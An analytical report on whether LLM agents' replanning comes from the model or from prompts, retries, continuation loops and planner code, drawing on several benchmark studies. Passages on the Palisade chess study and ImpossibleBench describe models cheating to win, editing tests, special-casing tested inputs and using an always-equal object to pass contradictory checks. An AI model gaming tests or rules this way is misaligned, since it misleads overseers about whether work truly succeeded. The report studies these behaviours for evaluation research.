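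Together, these lines amount to a short recovery procedure in which the model checks the data, calls the tool again, looks for another route, and stops if there is none. The model still has to notice which result is wrong and pick the substitute tool, but the developers supplied the general plan. They also allowed the model to stop when it found no other route, which explains a good part of the improvement.

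A quarter of ToolMaze's tasks are simple chains with no alternative route. If a tool in such a chain fails permanently, the only correct response is to stop and report the failure, and ToolMaze counts that as success. Separating these tasks from the rest shows where each model's gain on visible permanent errors came from.

| Model | No other route, standard prompt | No other route, failure-aware prompt | Other routes exist, standard prompt | Other routes exist, failure-aware prompt |
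|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 60% | 37% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5% | 39% | 45% | 49% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3% | 16% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 21% | 34% | 46% |

Gemini's success rate after visible permanent errors rose from 30% to 42.5%, but only because it correctly gave up more often. On tasks with another route available, it did no better than with the standard prompt. DeepSeek and GLM show nearly the same pattern. Sonnet did find other routes more often, and on this evidence it is the clearest case among the four of an instruction leading to more replanning. The average success rate combines correct stopping with successful rerouting, so Gemini's rise could be mistaken for greater resourcefulness.

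The results also show that an instruction to finish everything, with no accepted way to stop, can produce poor behaviour when an agent cannot finish. With the standard prompt, none of the four models handled more than 9% of the hopeless tasks correctly. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the agent kept calling later tools in the chain after the failure. Those calls might look like persistence in a log, but they could no longer achieve anything.

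The two prompts differ in at least five ways, so ToolMaze can't show which one caused the effect. A cleaner comparison would add one line at a time, as the factorial experiments described later do.

### Being told that the ordinary way will fail

Whether a new approach came from the model or its instructions is most disputed when the approach breaks the rules. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), by the AI risk research group Palisade Research, describes agents instructed to win against a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length before answering, often cheated without further encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

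That extra sentence does part of the replanning, even though it reads like a neutral fact about the opponent. An agent replanning on its own has to work out from its losing position that ordinary play won't win. Here the researchers gave the model that conclusion and left it to think of something else. The study therefore shows what GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would do with a conclusion they had not reached themselves. The finding about o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 is less open to this objection, since they looked for another way without the hint.

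The researchers told every model to win, which explains why the models kept trying. It explains the cheating less well, because a person asked to win at chess normally assumes that they should follow the rules. How far a model should infer the same from a short prompt is debatable, so readers can agree on what happened in the study and disagree about what it shows. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the split between them may not hold for current ones.

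### Is obedience to the instruction the model's own persistence?

One could object that the effect of a prompt shouldn't be subtracted, because it is the model that follows the instruction to persist, and a weaker model given the same instruction would fail. ToolMaze partly supports this objection. The same failure-aware text raised Sonnet's score by 20 points and MiniMax's by 3. Since the tasks, tools and faults were identical, the difference must lie in the models or in how well the wording suits them. Cursor's experience with GPT-5 is a reason to take the wording explanation seriously, and MiniMax might gain more from a differently written prompt.

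The objection is strongest when it concerns the quality of the route the model chooses. The instruction "Keep going until the file is on disk" doesn't mention a mirror. If the model sees a timeout, infers that the server is down and searches for a copy elsewhere, the instruction explains why it was still working, but the idea came from the model. The objection weakens as the prompt becomes more specific. If the prompt says that other combinations of tools may work, the model already knows from the prompt that another route exists.

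The objection proves much less about motivation. A run with a persistence instruction supports the claim that a model can find another way when a developer tells it to keep going, but not the claim that it looks for another way whenever something blocks it. Evidence for the second claim has to come from runs without such an instruction. Even then the prompt is not quite neutral, because what a model does without instructions depends on its training, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5 have different defaults.

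For some purposes, the first claim matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend persistence instructions to their customers, so a good share of deployed agents probably run with one. A model that works around a safeguard only when its prompt contains such a line will still do so in those products. A developer who finds that the line is responsible can quickly rewrite it and add a way for the model to report that it is stuck. Fixing a model that works around safeguards without the line requires changing the model itself or adding a barrier in the harness that works whatever the model does.

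## What do automatic retries and "continue" messages add?

A persistence instruction works only if the model follows it. Program code issues automatic retries and continuation messages, so the agent gets further attempts even when the model would have stopped. Part of the benefit comes from the number of attempts alone. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, as with an outer loop that restarts the whole agent. An agent that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would succeed in about 67% of runs that allow five.

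This gain depends on being able to recognise a successful attempt, a condition that Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, takes from earlier research on repeated sampling. The condition is easy to meet for a download, because the file is either on disk or not, but it can be hard to meet for a bug fix or a written analysis. An agent that makes five attempts, cannot tell them apart and submits one at random is still right only 20% of the time.

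Most real checks lie somewhere in between. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct answer but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the harness stops at the first accepted answer. Each attempt then ends the run with probability $a = p+(1-p)f$, and the run ends with a correct answer with probability

$$\frac{p}{a}\left(1-(1-a)^k\right).$$

With $p=0.2$, $k=5$ and $f=0.1$, the run ends with a correct answer 58% of the time, a wrong answer that passes the test 23% of the time, and no passing answer 19% of the time. Retrying against an imperfect test increases both real and false successes.

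Attempts are rarely independent. If the model has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, it averages 20% on one attempt, but five attempts raise that only to 46%. Earlier failures that stay in the model's input can help later attempts, but they can also lead the model to keep returning to the same mistaken idea.

### What harnesses do when the model stops

By default, Inspect sends a message urging a stopped model to proceed. UK AISI documents that a developer can replace this message with a function that runs after every model output and can end the run, continue silently, or send a message even when the model did call a tool. Such a function could end the run whenever the model reports that it is blocked. If a developer removes the submit tool, the run by default ends as soon as the model stops calling tools. Two researchers could therefore both say they measured persistence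 with Inspect's standard agent, even if one's runs continued when the model stopped calling tools and the other's ended.

Loops around coding agents also prompt the model again when it stops. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, catches the agent when it tries to exit a session and gives it the same prompt again, keeping all file changes. The model can't end the session by deciding it is finished until the loop's own completion condition is met.

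Claude Code also has a built-in `/goal` command that adds a judge to the loop. The user types a condition, for example that all tests in a folder pass. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn the harness sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict and a short reason. A verdict of "met" or "impossible" ends the goal. After "not yet met", Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance. The judge can't run commands or read files, so it can make mistakes, like the imperfect test suite above. Its error rate depends on how fully the working model has shown its results.

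Unlike a bare "continue", the judge's reason can suggest a new approach. In the download example, a judge might write that the agent has not yet tried any other host. If the agent then tried a mirror, both the prompt to continue and the idea would have come from the harness. A stated purpose of the feature is to take the decision to stop away from the working model. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that with defined success criteria, Claude does not have to judge what is "good enough" and end early.

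OpenAI's Codex has a command of the same name, which the company's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends to users who would otherwise type "Keep going" or "Try the next likely fix" after every turn. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls it Codex's version of the Ralph loop, built mainly on prompts that the harness injects at the end of a turn. According to 60ke's Chinese-language reading of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, those prompts enter the model's input as hidden user messages.

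Codex and Claude Code both limit automatic continuation. Codex continues only when no user input is waiting and budget remains, and it holds back the next continuation if an automatic turn contains no tool call. Claude Code returns control to the user after several turns in a row without tool use. These tool-use checks stop a model that only produces text, but not one that keeps issuing futile commands, because they don't measure progress.

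OpenAI also advises users to write a blocked stop condition into each goal, so that the agent knows when to give up and what to report. However, Codex may restrict when the model can declare itself blocked. According to a copy of its tool instructions posted on the Chinese programming site CSDN, the model can do so only after the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns. If the copy is accurate, a model that follows the rule will keep trying to reach a dead server for three turns, even if it concluded in the first that trying was hopeless.

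### A script that replies "keep working"

To measure what an automatic reply can add, Rodionov built two versions of a Codex-based agent that differ in a single instruction. In the baseline version, he instructed the model to continue until it had completed the task. In the stop-and-report version, he instructed it to continue while it was confident and, at any problem or ambiguity, to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action".

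The "me" in the instruction was a script that did not read the reports. It resumed the same conversation with a reminder to keep working toward the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if needed. The baseline model got the same reminder if it returned early, so the instruction mainly changed how often the model handed back control. If the model then took no action in the environment, the script warned it that the run would stop unless it made progress.

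Rodionov ran both versions unchanged on three benchmarks, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort each. The first was the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which are visual puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Its score rewards finishing levels in few actions. The other two were 106 labyrinths with hidden maps from AGI Maze and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most results are averages of three full runs of the benchmark.

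On ARC-AGI-3, the changed instruction raised the average score by 1.37 to 7.29 points. The table gives the scores in percent, with the number of weighted tokens used, in millions, in brackets. The two columns on the right are for agents with control code written for ARC-AGI-3.

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Stop-and-report with scripted resets | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
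| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

On AGI Maze, stop-and-report scored up to 5.23 points higher in seven of eight comparisons and 0.20 points lower in the other. Rodionov developed the wording on ARC-AGI-3 without looking at maze results, so the gain on AGI Maze didn't come from tuning to that test. On Terminal-Bench, the differences ranged from 1.50 points lower to 2.25 points higher, with no consistent direction.

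Some of these gains could be due to chance. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, one stop-and-report run on ARC-AGI-3 scored 58.5, while the other two scored 49.5 and 49.1, both below the baseline average. The high-scoring run also used by far the most tokens. GPT-5.5 at high effort was the only configuration in which every stop-and-report run beat every baseline run.

Token use also rose, by about 2% to 52% on ARC-AGI-3 and 7% to 40% on the mazes. Rodionov concludes that the experiments cannot separate better control from more computation. The strongest hint of better control is GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort, which gained 6.5 points while using 2% more tokens, though the scores of its individual runs overlap with the baseline's. Token totals are also hard to compare, because an agent that reaches a further level has more work to do. A baseline with the same token budget would be a fairer comparison,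 much like the resampling control for reflection steps.

The scripted resets moved one more decision from the model to the script. The task description explains that a player who loses an ARC-AGI-3 game has to issue a reset to try the level again. Rodionov forbade the model to reset and told it to report a lost game, so that the script could issue the reset. This change closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap between stop-and-report and the specialised agent, whose harness also sorts observations by level and attempt and requires the model to maintain a written account of the game's rules. With GPT-5.5 the change more than doubled the cost, so much of the gain may come from extra play. With GPT-5.6 Sol the cost rose only 5% to 11%, for gains of 2.4 and 7.3 points.

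In a log from the version with scripted resets, the agent would appear to start again after each defeat, but the harness would have started every one of those attempts. In the simpler pair, the initiator labels count the baseline model's next step as unprompted when it meets a difficulty and carries on, but count the stop-and-report model's next step as prompted when it reports the same difficulty and then carries on. Anyone counting unprompted steps might conclude that the model had become less persistent, even though only a few lines of the prompt had changed and the agent usually scored higher.

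### Tasks that an honest agent cannot pass

In Rodionov's experiment, the agent always went back to work after reporting difficulty. That does little harm in a puzzle game, which has a solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied coding agents on tasks that have no legitimate solution.

ImpossibleBench uses 103 hard algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered their tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests demand two different outputs for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original fix or with no fix. The prompts forbade the agent to modify the tests, so an honest agent would score zero and any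 pass would count as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the tested input, or that counted its own calls so it could return a different result the second time. In one case GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that compares as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed. The main prompt told the model not to tailor its code to the tests and didn't suggest any of these methods, so the model came up with them itself, as in the CAPTCHA case.

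Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. One might expect the opposite if cheating were a last resort after honest effort had failed. Agents may cheat less on harder tasks because even a shortcut in a large codebase takes some understanding of the code.

Wording mattered a great deal on the smaller tasks. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems:

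- The loosest told the model to implement the function and pass all tests.
- A slightly stricter one dropped the demand to pass them.
- The next told the model to look for flawed tests and explain them, and added that a correct implementation mattered more than passing.
- The strictest told it to stop on finding a flaw, explain it, and not to shape the code to the tests.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of cases under both of the loosest prompts, so the demand to pass all tests was not necessary for the cheating. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated in 1% of cases and o3 in 33%. The prompt did not significantly affect scores on the unaltered problems. It had a smaller effect on cheating in SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and 55%. The main results all use the strict wording,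 so they show the cheating that remained despite a prompt meant to reduce it.

### What ten submissions added

The harness in these experiments let an agent submit up to ten times and reported which tests had failed. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks.

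Both increases are far smaller than independent attempts would produce. With a 33% chance of cheating at each submission, ten independent submissions would give a 98% chance of cheating at least once. The actual rise means that only about 7% of the runs that would not have cheated with one submission did so with more. Cheating therefore seems to depend much more on the model and the task than on how many times the harness sends the agent back. However, most agents could run the tests as often as they liked before submitting, so even a single submission could follow several attempts.

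The extra submissions still added real successes where the tests were right and false ones where they were wrong, as expected with imperfect tests. Some of the three-point gain on ordinary tasks may also be false. Zhong and colleagues read some of the passing runs that an automated monitor had flagged on unaltered tasks, and most of those runs did contain cheating.

### An exit option

The strict prompt told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, but the harness required every agent to complete a fixed number of turns. An agent that stopped and explained the contradiction still had turns to complete, and any honest submission it made would fail.

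Zhong and colleagues then told the model to submit a particular phrase to request human intervention if it identified an error in the task. The harness ended the run when the model submitted the phrase. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Performance on the unaltered tasks dropped slightly, which suggests that agents did not use the flag to escape most solvable problems.

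About five sixths of GPT-5's cheating therefore depended on having no accepted way to stop. The 54% rate applies when the model has to submit something and honest work always fails. It is weak evidence that the model was determined to make the tests pass, since the model mostly stopped when it could. The remaining 9% is better evidence of that, because in those runs the model could have stopped but cheated anyway. The 54% rate still matters to anyone who plans to run the model in a loop that doesn't accept a report of being blocked.

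The exit option tells the model that the task may contain errors and that reporting them is acceptable. It also ends the run sooner, which leaves fewer chances to cheat. Fewer chances can't explain much of the drop, since extra submissions added little cheating on average. The effects of the permission and the early end are harder to separate, but one test would be to keep the text and let the run continue after the model flags an error. If cheating stayed low, the permission would matter more than the early end.

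The agent in ImpossibleBench could end its own run when it met an obstacle, but the working model in a product cannot always do so. Under Claude Code's `/goal`, a separate judge decides whether a condition is impossible. If the working model reports a contradiction and the judge returns "not yet met", the run continues. A cheating rate measured with a direct exit may therefore underestimate cheating by an agent in such a loop.

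Claude Opus 4.1's small drop has at least two possible explanations. The model may have preferred passing the tests to reporting the problem, or it may not have recognised that it was blocked. In one run, the task was to stop a database tool from using outdated option names, but the altered test required one. Opus reasoned that the code should stay compatible with the old behaviour and wrote a solution that passed the test. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A model that thinks it has resolved the contradiction has no reason to use an exit. Making the test files read-only was more effective against this model, because it cheated mainly by editing them.

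All the models in the study date from 2025, and current models may respond differently to the same exit.

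## Do reflection steps and planner modules produce new plans, or only more attempts?

When an agent succeeds with a different approach after a reflection step, the new plan may have come from the model's comment on the failure. But the agent also got another attempt, which by itself raises the chance of success. It was usually also told that its last answer was wrong, which rules out one answer. To show that the comment helped, an experimenter has to compare the agent with one that gets the same number of attempts and the same feedback about failure, but no comment.

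### Reflexion, step by step

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described the loop that most of the later experiments test. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator (a model, a test or a fixed rule) scores the attempt. After a failure, a separate model call reads the score and the record of the attempt and writes a short comment on what went wrong and what to do next time. The harness keeps the last one to three comments and adds them to the model's input for the next attempt, but the model doesn't change.

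In one task from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug at one desk, walked to a second desk that had no lamp, and twice tried to use a lamp there. In its comment on the failed attempt, the model noted that the lamp was on the first desk and planned to start there. It followed this plan on the second attempt and succeeded. This is replanning as defined earlier, because the model used its failed attempt to find a better route.

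The harness, however, chose when to replan. The ALFWorld environment signals only success, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule for detecting failure. The harness asks for a reflection if the agent gets the same response to the same action for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. It then resets the room, which is impossible in many real tasks. The model contributes only the idea for the next attempt, although in a log the agent also seems to realise that it is stuck and decide to start over.

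The harness used other triggers on other tasks. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it compared each answer with the correct one. On programming tasks, it ran up to six tests that the model had written. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version in which an evaluator scores the record after every action, and a score of zero triggers a reflection.

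Shinn and colleagues also let a model judge whether an attempt had failed, which moves the decision to replan from the harness to the model. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tried this with small open models on two maths benchmarks. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged all its answers correct, so it never reflected.

With the fixed rule, the ALFWorld agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. The comparison agent had the same rule and resets, but the harness never prompted it to reflect. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, and the Reflexion agent finished 22 percentage points ahead. On HotPotQA, agents that retried without reflecting never solved a question they had failed the first time, even though the settings allowed their outputs to vary. Both results suggest that the reflections helped in a way that extra attempts alone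 did not.

A programming experiment suggests that the comments depend on the evaluator. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and still 60% when it could test and revise its code without writing comments. With both tests and comments, it solved 68%. With comments but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when a program already worked, so it kept making harmful edits. Each 8-point difference is four problems, so chance could explain much of it.

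Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that matches a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its comments weren't helpful. They concluded that the method cannot solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration, which are the tasks where an agent most needs a new plan.

### When the harness knows the answer

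On HotPotQA, the harness used the correct answer to decide whether the agent should try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this signal contributes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the harness stopped the loop as soon as an answer was correct. In the other, the model got no information about whether it was right.

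With the signal, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 49% to 59% on HotPotQA. Without it, two rounds of review lowered accuracy to 89% on GSM8K and 43% on HotPotQA.

The difference follows from how the loop stops. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

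$$a' = a + (1-a)\,r - a\,d.$$

If the harness stops whenever an answer is right, $d$ is zero and accuracy cannot fall, however poor the review is. Without a signal that an answer was right, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Guessing alone can produce a large gain when the harness has access to the correct answer. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, correcting about 57% of its wrong answers in two rounds. Each question has five options. Guessing at random among the remaining four, without repeats, would correct 50% of the wrong answers in two tries, so most of the gain needs no reflection.

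Huang and colleagues found a different problem with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. On a task that asks for text containing a given list of concepts, the original prompts raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven model calls. However, the review prompt gave clearer instructions about the task than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved these instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and the review then lowered the score to 75.1. The original improvement came from instructions missing from the first prompt, rather than from the model rethinking its output.

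### The same number of fresh attempts

A reflecting agent also uses more computation than an agent that answers once. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) controlled for this by comparing repair with resampling. In the repair condition, a model wrote several programs, received the error messages from failed tests, explained each fault and wrote a corrected version. In the control, the same model wrote the same total number of programs from scratch. Each condition succeeded if any of its programs passed the tests.

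On 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming puzzles, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how it divided its attempts between writing new programs and repairing old ones. Ten fresh programs with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh programs, but two fresh programs with ten repairs each succeeded only 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh ones. Varied starting points helped more than repeated repair of the same program. Repair did better on harder problems, where GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% over writing only fresh programs.

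When human programmers explained the faults in place of GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's own explanations therefore limited how well it could repair programs.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) varied the criticism GPT-4 received while solving four kinds of problem, with 100 instances of each. The Game of 24 asks for a way to combine four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring asks for colours such that no two connected points match. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same with obscured names. The critic was either GPT-4 itself or a program that never makes a mistake. The program reported either just that the answer was wrong or also what the first error was. In the control, the harness repeated the original question, without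 mentioning earlier answers, until the program accepted an answer.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
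| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, fresh attempts did as well as any kind of feedback. On the Game of 24, feedback did better than 15 fresh attempts and slightly worse than 25. The 25 fresh attempts don't necessarily use more tokens, because their prompts stay short while each round of feedback adds to the prompt. GPT-4 judged its own colourings poorly, rejecting 113 of 118 correct ones, so the loop discarded correct answers and went on to worse ones.

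Blocksworld is an exception. GPT-4's success rate rose to 87% when it was told the first error in its plan, far higher than when it made fresh attempts or was told only that the plan was wrong. With 100 instances, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4 used the feedback to choose a better plan, which is replanning in the full sense. The same kind of feedback didn't help when the names in the problems were obscured. Perhaps GPT-4 could act on it only when the actions had familiar meanings, but the experiment doesn't test this.

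### A failure notice with no content

A model may also do worse because it sees its own failed answer. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated this effect from the value of the feedback. He used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 378 short Python tasks. After a failed first program, the harness allowed up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions:

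- The model received only the original task, as if for the first time.
- The model also saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong.
- The model saw the program and the actual test output.
- The model saw the program and the test output, and had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

The notice acts as a placebo. It looks like feedback but has none of the information in real test output, so any advantage of the real output over the notice measures how much that information helps. The advantage was 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for the three sizes, and Verma could not distinguish any of these from zero.

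The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt and 68.8% when it retried with test output, an apparent gain of 12 points from feedback. But it solved 74.9% when it made fresh attempts without seeing its earlier ones. Retrying with test output therefore seems better than a single attempt but worse than starting over.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. When the prompt contained the failed program, the model wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Written reflection reduced the copying somewhat but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as fresh attempts. In this report's terms, self-repair mostly produced retries that looked like attempts at replanning. The fresh attempts were more varied, but they weren't replanning either, because the model never saw the failure.

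At 7 billion parameters the harm had almost disappeared, with reflection reaching 82.8% and fresh attempts 82.0%, a difference well within chance. Across six configurations from two families of models, the harm from seeing a failed program fell steadily as first attempts improved, with a correlation of 0.96. Part of this trend is arithmetic, since better models leave fewer failed tasks for a retry to affect. Per failed task, the harm stays between 14% and 18% in the four weaker configurations and falls to about 11% and 7% in the two strongest. Anchoring probably weakens as models improve, but less smoothly than the correlation suggests.

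Mirzaei obtained a similar result in maths, where no test can identify the right answer. His control took the most common answer from several fresh attempts, using as many tokens as the method it was compared with. The more elaborate method did not reliably beat this control in any of 36 comparisons, which covered seven methods and three model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always reflects still trailed the control by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

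### Do the results hold for larger and newer models?

These controls used GPT-4 and older or much smaller models, so their numbers don't carry over directly to the flagship models of 2026. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested models from in between, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 216 contest programming problems. They compared repeated, independent requests for a complete solution with SWE-agent, a harness in which the model can write, execute and debug code. With up to $2 or 50 model calls per problem, the independent attempts solved more problems than SWE-agent, both at equal cost and at an equal number of calls.

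They also derive a measure for comparing methods under a fixed budget. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independent repetition within a large budget works best for the method with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}.$$

Suppose a fresh attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent run costs 20 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. Ten fresh attempts would cost the same as one agent run, and at least one of them would succeed about 97% of the time. Agent runs become expensive because the model rereads a growing input at each step. In one problem that Dong and Shigida studied closely, cost rose almost with the square of the number of calls.

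The contest had a judge that could pick out a correct program among many wrong ones, and each problem's text contained everything needed to solve it. Dong and Shigida say their findings don't diminish the value of agents in interactive work such as software engineering. This limit matters for replanning because an agent can learn things during interactive work that it could not have worked out from the task, such as the timeout in the download example. A fresh attempt with no memory of that timeout is as likely as the first to go to the dead server. Li and colleagues found that every change of strategy in their matched runs resolved the failure, which fits this explanation, although those runs had no resampling control.

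Gains from a second pass are also harder to interpret in newer models. Many of them reason at length before answering and may run out of tokens first, in which case a second pass helps by producing an answer. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that sampling and voting improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, by six points on average, while deepening a single line of reasoning gave inconsistent results. In models with long reasoning, much of the benefit of sampling came from getting answers where a single pass had produced none.

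*The Calibration Floor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about self-correction in two large models, Hy3 and Nemotron. A second pass raised Hy3's score by 8 points on GSM8K and by 27.5 on the knowledge test MMLU, but accuracy did not change on questions where both passes gave a readable answer. Format repairs can therefore explain the whole gain, though the paper calls this evidence exploratory. A higher token limit on the first attempt may solve the problem with less compute. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), raising that limit from 4,096 to 6,144 tokens added 9 points on a set of maths problems, and raising it to 8,192 added 8 more.

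Experiments on current models still need a budget-matched control, but the finding that feedback is worthless does not carry over to these models. A flagship model that reads an error and then finds a mirror may well be using the error. To show that it is, a researcher would have to compare it with the same model making fresh attempts with the same budget.

### A planner that plays Battleship

Planner modules raise the same problem of credit, and with these modules the harness can write the plan itself. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) split a planning agent into four layers and measured each one. The agent played a version of Battleship on an 8-by-8 board with 14 hidden ship cells. It had 40 shots and 15 questions, and one observation in ten was false. Each version of the agent played 54 games, on 18 boards with three random seeds each.

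The first layer, belief, keeps 500 guesses about where the ships could be, updates them after each observation and fires at the most likely cell. The planning layer simulates possible shots and questions one step ahead and picks the one that should narrow the guesses most. The reflection layer tracks how well recent predictions have matched events. If confidence stays low and a simulated change looks better, it switches to one of several preset strategies. These three layers are ordinary code. The last layer, revision, calls a language model, but only when the reflection layer's conditions for a change hold.

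| Version | Turns with a model call | Questions per game | Games won, of 54 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief only | 0% | 0 | 27 | 50.0% |
| Belief and planning | 0% | 11.9 | 40 | 74.1% |
| Reflection added but switched off | 0% | 8.0 | 31 | 57.4% |
| Reflection switched on | 0% | 8.0 | 30 | 55.6% |
| Model-written revision added | 4.3% | 8.9 | 29 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 100% | 12.4 | 16 | 29.6% |
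| GPT-5 mini alone | 100% | 14.2 | 42 | 77.8% |

Planning added 24.1 points without a single model call, by far the largest gain. The confidence intervals for the first two versions, 37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%, overlap slightly, although Jung and Son say they do not. A direct test of the two win rates still favours planning, if one treats the games as independent. The cause of the gain is less certain, because the planner asked about 12 questions per game and the belief-only version asked none. Jung and Son reply that the planner also chose and timed its questions well, but they tested no version that asked as many questions without planning.

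Installing the reflection layer, even switched off, lowered the win rate by 16.7 points because it came with a different policy for asking questions. With it switched on, the agent lost only one more game, but the preset strategies had large effects on individual boards, rescuing some games and interrupting attacks that were going well in others. In one game the harness changed strategy on turns 2, 12 and 15 and won, while the same agent without reflection used all 40 shots and lost. In a log, the winning game would look like an agent reconsidering its approach three times, although no language model took part.

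The model acted on only 4.3% of turns, and that version won one game fewer than the one with preset strategies, though it scored slightly higher on a measure of targeting accuracy. This result shows what a small, locally run model added in a narrow role, but little about what models can do in the game. GPT-5 mini, called on every turn without any of the four layers, won about as often as the planner. Either the harness or the model could supply the planning, so a small contribution from one of them in a combined agent isn't evidence that it couldn't have done the work alone.

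### Why the planner has to be outside the prompt

Jung and Son write the harness as $H = (B, P, R, V)$, for belief, planning, reflection and revision. With $\Phi$ as the measured performance, here the win rate, the contribution of part $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \Phi(H) - \Phi(H_{-i}),$$

where $H_{-i}$ is the harness without that part, or with a neutral substitute in its place.

Jung and Son added layers one at a time, so the 24.1 points in the table are the gain from adding planning to belief. The formula instead defines planning's contribution as the loss from removing it from the complete four-layer harness, and they report no version with belief, reflection and revision but no planning. The two figures agree only if planning helps equally whatever else the harness contains. The drop after they added the reflection layer is a reason to doubt this.

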